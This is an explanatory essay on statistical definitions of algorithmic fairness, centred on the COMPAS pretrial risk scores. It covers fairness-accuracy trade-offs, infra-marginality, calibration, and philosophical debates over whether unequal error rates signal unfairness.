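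Cofone and Khern-am-nuai measured the trade-off again in 2026, using COMPAS data with the cut-off error corrected. They compared a standard model with one adjusted to approach statistical parity. Accuracy fell by 31% for black defendants and by 4.5% for everyone else. People wrongly rated high risk fell from 90 to 3, while reoffenders wrongly rated low risk rose from 231 to 421. (The article defines "false positive" in two opposite ways, and these figures use the definition from its discussion of the cost of fairness.) The adjusted model therefore rated 277 fewer people high risk. A model that flags almost nobody can easily satisfy statistical parity, but it misses reoffenders because it is lenient, so these losses are a poor guide to those parity would cause at a fixed detention rate.

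The two authors discount the losses for a different reason. Their outcome was any rearrest, and they argue that a fairness constraint can correct for biased arrests, so a model that predicts arrests less well may predict crime just as well. This is possible but would take some luck, because statistical parity removes the whole gap in detention rates, whether biased arrests caused all of it or a tenth of it. They also cite research on model multiplicity, which finds that many models can be equally accurate at the same task while treating groups differently. A court could choose the least unequal of these models without losing accuracy, which would narrow the gap but might not close it.

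The best evidence for a small trade-off comes from outside the COMPAS data. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) studied four programmes with limited places: mental health outreach to people at risk of jail in Kansas, housing inspections in San Jose, support for students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador, and help for school projects seeking donations. Standard models reached people in need much more often in some groups than in others. In the Kansas programme, the rate was at least 40% higher for white people than for black people. Rodolfa and colleagues set a separate threshold for each group to equalise these rates, keeping the number of places fixed. Precision, the share of selected cases that needed help, changed by no more than one percentage point in any programme.

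These programmes differ from pretrial detention in two ways that could reduce the trade-off involved in fairness. They offer help, so the researchers equalised the share of needy people reached rather than the share of harmless people detained. They also select few cases. The El Salvador programme had places for 10,000 of about 300,000 students, or 3%, whereas the Broward court detains 30% of defendants. Rodolfa and colleagues suspect that larger programmes would face greater trade-offs, because thresholds might have to move further to equalise the rates. However, when they varied the number of places in the Kansas programme, they found essentially no loss of precision at any size they tried.

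The results may also be closer to the Broward estimates than they appear, because the two papers measure losses differently. In the invented case of 1,000 defendants, suppose that 75 of the 300 people detained under the single threshold would have committed a violent crime. Under statistical parity, that number would fall to about 69. The six additional crimes would be a 9% increase in violent crime by the Broward measure, but they would lower precision by only two points, from 25% to 23%. Under conditional statistical parity, precision would fall by about one point, which Rodolfa and colleagues would call negligible.

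## The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness: the case against formal definitions

The 2017 paper estimated the trade-offs of imposing fairness rules but did not examine whether those rules measure fairness. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argued that three popular definitions measure it poorly: ignoring traits such as race and gender, equalising error rates, and calibration. They recommended, as a starting point, applying a single threshold to the most accurate risk estimates available. In 2023 they published a rewritten version with Johann Gaebler, Hamed Nilforoshan and Ravi Shroff in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They kept many of the examples but asked policymakers to judge algorithms by their consequences, an approach that can sometimes favour different thresholds for different groups.

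### Ignoring protected traits

The simplest fairness rule bars an algorithm from using race or gender. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that this does not prevent discrimination, since literacy tests kept black Americans from voting until the 1960s without mentioning race. Their main objection is that the rule can also create unequal treatment.

COMPAS does not consider gender, and women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories. In Broward County, women with a score of seven reoffend about as often as men with a score of five, and a similar two-point gap appears across the scale. Corbett-Davies, Goel and colleagues put the reoffending rate at a score of seven below 50% for women and above 60% for men in 2018, and at about 55% and 65% in 2023. A judge who detained everyone with a score of seven or more would therefore hold women to a stricter standard than men. Wisconsin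 avoids the problem by using separate tools for men and women. The state's Supreme Court approved this in *State v. Loomis* (2016), reasoning that it makes the scores more accurate, but did not rule on equal protection.

The objection applies only to traits that improve the predictions. Adding race did not improve the 2017 model, so the objection is not a clear reason for Broward County to add it.

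### Infra-marginality

A court with a single risk threshold treats people at the margin alike, in that the least risky black defendant it detains is as risky as the least risky white defendant. But a false positive rate averages over everyone who would not offend, including many people far from the threshold, so it depends on how risk is distributed within each group as well as on the threshold. Economists call this problem infra-marginality and had encountered it long before in tests for discrimination by police.

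Groups with different base rates always have different risk distributions, but the problem can also arise when the base rates are equal. Suppose a court detains everyone with an estimated risk above 25%. Two groups each contain 100 defendants, 20 of whom would commit a violent crime. In group A, every defendant has an estimated risk of 20%, so the court detains nobody and the false positive rate is zero. In group B, 50 defendants have a risk of 10% and 50 have a risk of 30%. The court detains the second 50, of whom 35 would not offend, so the false positive rate is 35 out of 80, or 44%. The groups differ only in that the court can distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk defendants in group B but not in group A.

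Worse data can equalize false positive rates, although Hardt and colleagues hoped that requiring equal error rates would push courts to collect better data. If the court in this example lost the information that separates the two halves of group B, everyone in the group would have an estimated risk of 20% and the false positive rate would fall to zero. Worse data do not explain the gap in Broward County, where Corbett-Davies and Goel found an AUC of 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. When they merged low-risk and high-risk black defendants into larger and larger blocks and gave everyone in a block its average risk, the false positive rates became equal once the AUC for black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance. The black defendants still detained at that point were mostly unlucky rather than especially dangerous.

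This is a strong objection to equalising false positive rates alone. It is weaker against equalised odds, the stricter rule that Hardt and colleagues proposed, which also requires the court to detain the same share of each group's would-be offenders. If the scores for black defendants were nearly random, the court would detain black would-be offenders hardly more often than other black defendants, while the scores for white defendants would still identify offenders fairly well. The degraded scores would therefore probably violate equalised odds.

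Corbett-Davies and Goel also argue that equalising false positive rates can harm both groups. In their data, police rearrested 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. If the best policy is to detain everyone whose risk is above 25%, the most efficient way to equalise the rates is to raise the threshold to about 31% for black defendants and lower it to about 17% for white defendants. (The 2018 paper prints these two thresholds the other way round, which must be a slip, because it later describes the white threshold as too strict and the black one as too lenient.) White defendants with a risk between 17% and 25% then go to jail although detaining them is not worthwhile. Black defendants with a risk between 25% and 31% go free, and since most victims of violent crime know their attacker, the resulting crimes mainly harm black communities.

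The argument about white defendants is straightforward. The argument about black communities holds only if 25% is the right threshold for them. Huq argues that detention harms black communities more than white ones, and if so, 25% might not be the right threshold.

A group's false positive rate can also fall when its members are worse off. Suppose a court detains 300 of the 1,000 black defendants who would not commit a violent crime. Prosecutors then start charging people, most of them black, with minor drug offences, and the court releases 500 new low-risk black defendants before trial. The false positive rate falls from 30% to 20%, even though the court still detains the same 300 people and 500 more face charges.

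### How calibrated scores can hide discrimination

"The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness" (2018) explains how a calibrated score can still hide discrimination, as the Washington Post article had warned. Suppose a bank refuses loans to anyone with a default risk above 20%. In a mostly black neighbourhood, half of the applicants have a 10% risk and half have a 50% risk. The bank ignores income and credit history and gives everyone in the neighbourhood the average risk score, 30%. Black and white applicants with that score default equally often, so the score is calibrated, but the bank has refused every creditworthy applicant who lives there. This closely resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods.

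The same trick works in court. If a designer gave every white defendant in Broward County the white average of 12%, the scores would still be calibrated, and a court with a 25% threshold would detain no white defendants.

Carelessness can have the same effect as malice. In a medical example from 2023, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues added errors to the recorded age and weight of Asian patients. The resulting diabetes scores were still calibrated, but the share of Asian patients above the screening threshold rose from 81% to 97%. Calibration is therefore a weaker defence for Northpointe than it might seem. It shows that a score of seven corresponds to about the same risk for black and white defendants, but not that the company used the information that would have separated safe defendants from dangerous ones.

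### Two families of definitions

The 2023 version sorts fairness definitions into two families. The first limits the disparities that decisions produce, and includes statistical parity and equal false positive rates. The second limits the effect of protected traits on decisions. The simplest definition in this family requires leaving race out of the model. Counterfactual fairness is stricter and requires that a decision would have been the same if the person's race, and everything it influenced, had been different. Path-specific fairness blocks only some of these influences. For example, a college might disregard the effect that race has on test scores through access to test preparation, but not its effect on how well prepared an applicant is.

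*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* begins with diabetes screening, where nobody has to lose for someone else to gain. Using a national health survey of about 15,000 adults, Corbett-Davies, Goel and colleagues estimated each person's risk of diabetes from age, body mass index and race. Earlier medical research recommended screening anyone with a risk of at least 1.5%. Under that threshold, doctors would screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. To screen 75% of both groups, they would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian patients and lower it to 1% for white patients. Some Asian patients would miss a test they needed, some white patients would have one they did not need, and nobody would gain. Equalising false positive rates, which are 79% and 67% under the common threshold, would harm patients in the same way.

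Leaving race out of the model does not help either. Asian Americans have diabetes more often than white Americans of the same age and body mass index, so when a race-blind model estimates a risk of 1.5%, the true risk is about 3% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients. "The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness" acknowledges that race-specific scores also have drawbacks, such as encouraging false beliefs about inherent racial differences, and that a race-blind model is sometimes nearly as good.

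Corbett-Davies, Goel and colleagues prove that in settings like the screening example, the best policy violates both statistical parity and equal false positive rates for almost every possible set of risk distributions. ("Almost every" is meant in the technical sense that exceptions exist, but a distribution drawn at random has zero probability of being one.) The screening example is convincing because each patient receives both the benefit and the burden of the test. In pretrial detention, the defendant bears most of the burden while other people are safer. Changing the threshold can therefore help defendants while harming potential victims, so the claim that nobody gains does not apply.

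### When goals compete

Corbett-Davies, Goel and colleagues then turn to college admissions, where goals do compete. They simulate one million applicants for 250,000 places. The admissions committee wants students who are likely to graduate and more students from a group that has had fewer educational opportunities. Members may disagree about how to balance these aims, but they would all reject a policy that is Pareto dominated, meaning that another policy does better on both.

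The simulation tested counterfactual fairness, path-specific fairness and three definitions that compare how applicants would do if admitted:

- Counterfactual equalised odds: among applicants who would graduate if admitted, the college admits the same share of each group, and it does the same among those who would not graduate.
- Principal fairness: the same, except that the college also takes into account whether applicants would graduate from another college if it rejected them.
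- Counterfactual predictive parity: among rejected applicants, the same share of each group would have graduated if admitted.

For every policy that satisfied any of the five definitions, the committee could have found another that produced a class both better prepared and more diverse.

Counterfactual fairness had the most extreme result, forcing the college to admit students by lottery. Suppose the applicant with the best chance of admission has a 60% chance. If that applicant had belonged to the other group, they might have had any test score, and the rule requires their average chance across those possibilities to also be 60%. Since nobody's chance is higher than 60%, everyone in the other group must have exactly 60%. Applying the rule in reverse gives the same chance to everyone in the applicant's own group. The version of path-specific fairness in the simulation had the same effect.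 The argument fails if race changes every score by the same fixed amount, but "The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness" considers that unlikely.

Their strongest theorem extends the simulation's result to almost every distribution of applicants for counterfactual equalised odds, principal fairness and path-specific fairness, but not for statistical parity or equal false positive rates. The difference depends on how many conditions a definition imposes. If the committee members agree on how to rank applicants within each group, every efficient policy consists of one threshold per group, so with two groups the college has two thresholds to choose. Because the number of places is limited, setting one threshold determines the other. Statistical parity adds one more condition, which the college may be able to meet through its choice of the first threshold. Counterfactual equalised odds adds two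 conditions, one for applicants who would graduate and one for those who would not, and two thresholds can almost never satisfy both of these as well as the limit on places. An appendix gives a similar result for ordinary equalised odds.

The abstract's claim that both families of definitions typically lead to dominated policies is a little too broad. Where goals compete, a policy that equalises false positive rates, which were the subject of ProPublica's complaint, can be efficient.

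The admissions analysis also limits the case for a single threshold. A committee that values diversity would set a lower bar for the disadvantaged group, which can be efficient. Two thresholds could also be efficient for a court that cared how wrongful detentions were divided between black and white defendants, a concern the 2017 objective left out. The estimated increase in violent crime would then be a tradeoff for that goal and would not show that using two thresholds was a mistake.

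### Whether unequal error rates are evidence of unfairness

Hellman accepts much of the statistical critique but thinks error rates are still useful. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, she argues that calibration concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness usually concerns how the judge should act. She argues that a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives is not unfair in itself but is a reason to suspect unfairness. For example, the data may be biased, or the algorithm may compound an earlier injustice.

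Infra-marginality makes a gap in error rates poor evidence that a court applies a double standard. But Hellman is also suspicious of how the risk distributions arose. If biased policing or past discrimination produced the difference in base rates, the gap in error rates is a sign of it, though examining the base rates would show the same thing more directly.

The philosopher Brian Hedden goes further than Hellman in arguing against error rates. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), he imagines people who each receive a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and are randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm predicts heads for every coin labelled above 0.5. In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. Half of the coins in each room land heads,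 so the base rates are equal. Yet the algorithm wrongly predicts heads for 3 of the 10 people in room A whose coins land tails, and for 4 of the 10 in room B.

The algorithm ignores the rooms and uses the only relevant fact, so Hedden considers it perfectly fair. He concludes that equal false positive rates cannot be a necessary condition of fairness. The example also violates nine other statistical criteria and satisfies only calibration. Hedden allows that a violation may still be evidence of unfairness, which is compatible with Hellman's view. He also points out that a fair prediction can lead to an unfair decision, in which case the remedy may be to change how officials use the score or to pursue wider social reform.

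In *People are not coins*, Eleonora Viganò, Corinna Hertweck, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi argue that morally different types of prediction call for different fairness constraints. Hertweck's (2023) summary presents the paper as an answer to Hedden. The two cases do differ, because a coin's label states that coin's own chance, whereas a risk score infers a defendant's chance from the records of other people. Hedden concedes that race, unlike a room, shapes people's lives and has been a basis of oppression. His example is a counterexample to the claim that fairness always requires equal error rates, but it does not settle whether fairness requires them of a court that scores people from groups with a history of oppression.

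### Judging policies by their consequences

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues illustrate their alternative with a hospital programme that gives extra care to patients with complex needs. Their data, which closely mirror real records, cover about 43,000 white and 5,600 black patients, and they assume the programme can take 2% of them, or roughly 1,000 people. If the hospital enrols the patients most likely to have high medical costs, it reaches 758 people who turn out to have high costs, and 205 of all those enrolled are black. If it must instead reach the same share of high-cost patients in each racial group, it enrols 747 high-cost patients and only 113 black patients. High costs are more common among the black patients, so the fairness rule sets a higher threshold for enrolling them. Among women aged 25 to 34 the pattern is reversed, and the same rule would enrol more black patients.

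The authors argue that the hospital should compare the possible outcomes directly and ask whether it is predicting the right thing. Repeating an analysis by Obermeyer and colleagues, they found that black patients were considerably more likely than white patients with similar predicted costs to have five or more chronic conditions. Cost is a poor measure of need, perhaps because black patients have worse access to care, and adjusting error rates does not address this. The hospital could do better still by choosing the patients whom the programme would help most. The estimated benefit had almost no relation to how many chronic conditions a patient had.

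This approach seems better than applying a formula without looking at the results, but it is harder to check from outside. ProPublica could calculate false positive rates from public records without Northpointe's cooperation, but testing whether a court has balanced safety and liberty properly requires first agreeing on how much to value each. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't scale easily and suggest borrowing from democratic lawmaking. Some of them have surveyed Americans about how to balance competing goals in public benefit programmes.

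Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions of bias reflect the decision maker's goals, because they define bias as a departure from maximum profit. The 2018 account of redlining is open to this objection because it identifies discrimination by the bank's lost profit. A bank that found it cheaper not to check individual credit histories could refuse the same applicants without losing profit, so the account would not count its refusals as discrimination. Kasy would instead study how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare between and within groups, which is closer to the 2023 position.

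### A test for double standards

Infra-marginality makes it hard for outsiders to detect a double standard from the results of decisions. Gaebler and Goel (2025) return to this problem in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, which combines two older tests. For police searches, one test compares how often officers search each group, and the other compares how often those searches find contraband. Either test can mislead on its own, but Gaebler and Goel prove that if officers search black people more often and find contraband on them less often, the officers are searching them on weaker grounds. The proof assumes that the proportion of people at each risk level who belong to a given group either keeps rising or keeps falling as risk increases. This was approximately true in the four areas they checked, including COMPAS scores.

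They applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies. Comparing search results alone suggested discrimination against white people in a third of the large agencies, but the combined test found widespread discrimination against black and Hispanic people.

The same test would be inconclusive on ProPublica's COMPAS figures if we treat a medium or high score as the decision. COMPAS flagged black defendants more often than white defendants, which suggests a stricter standard for black defendants. But the black defendants it flagged also reoffended slightly more often than the white defendants it flagged, which suggests a more lenient standard for black defendants.
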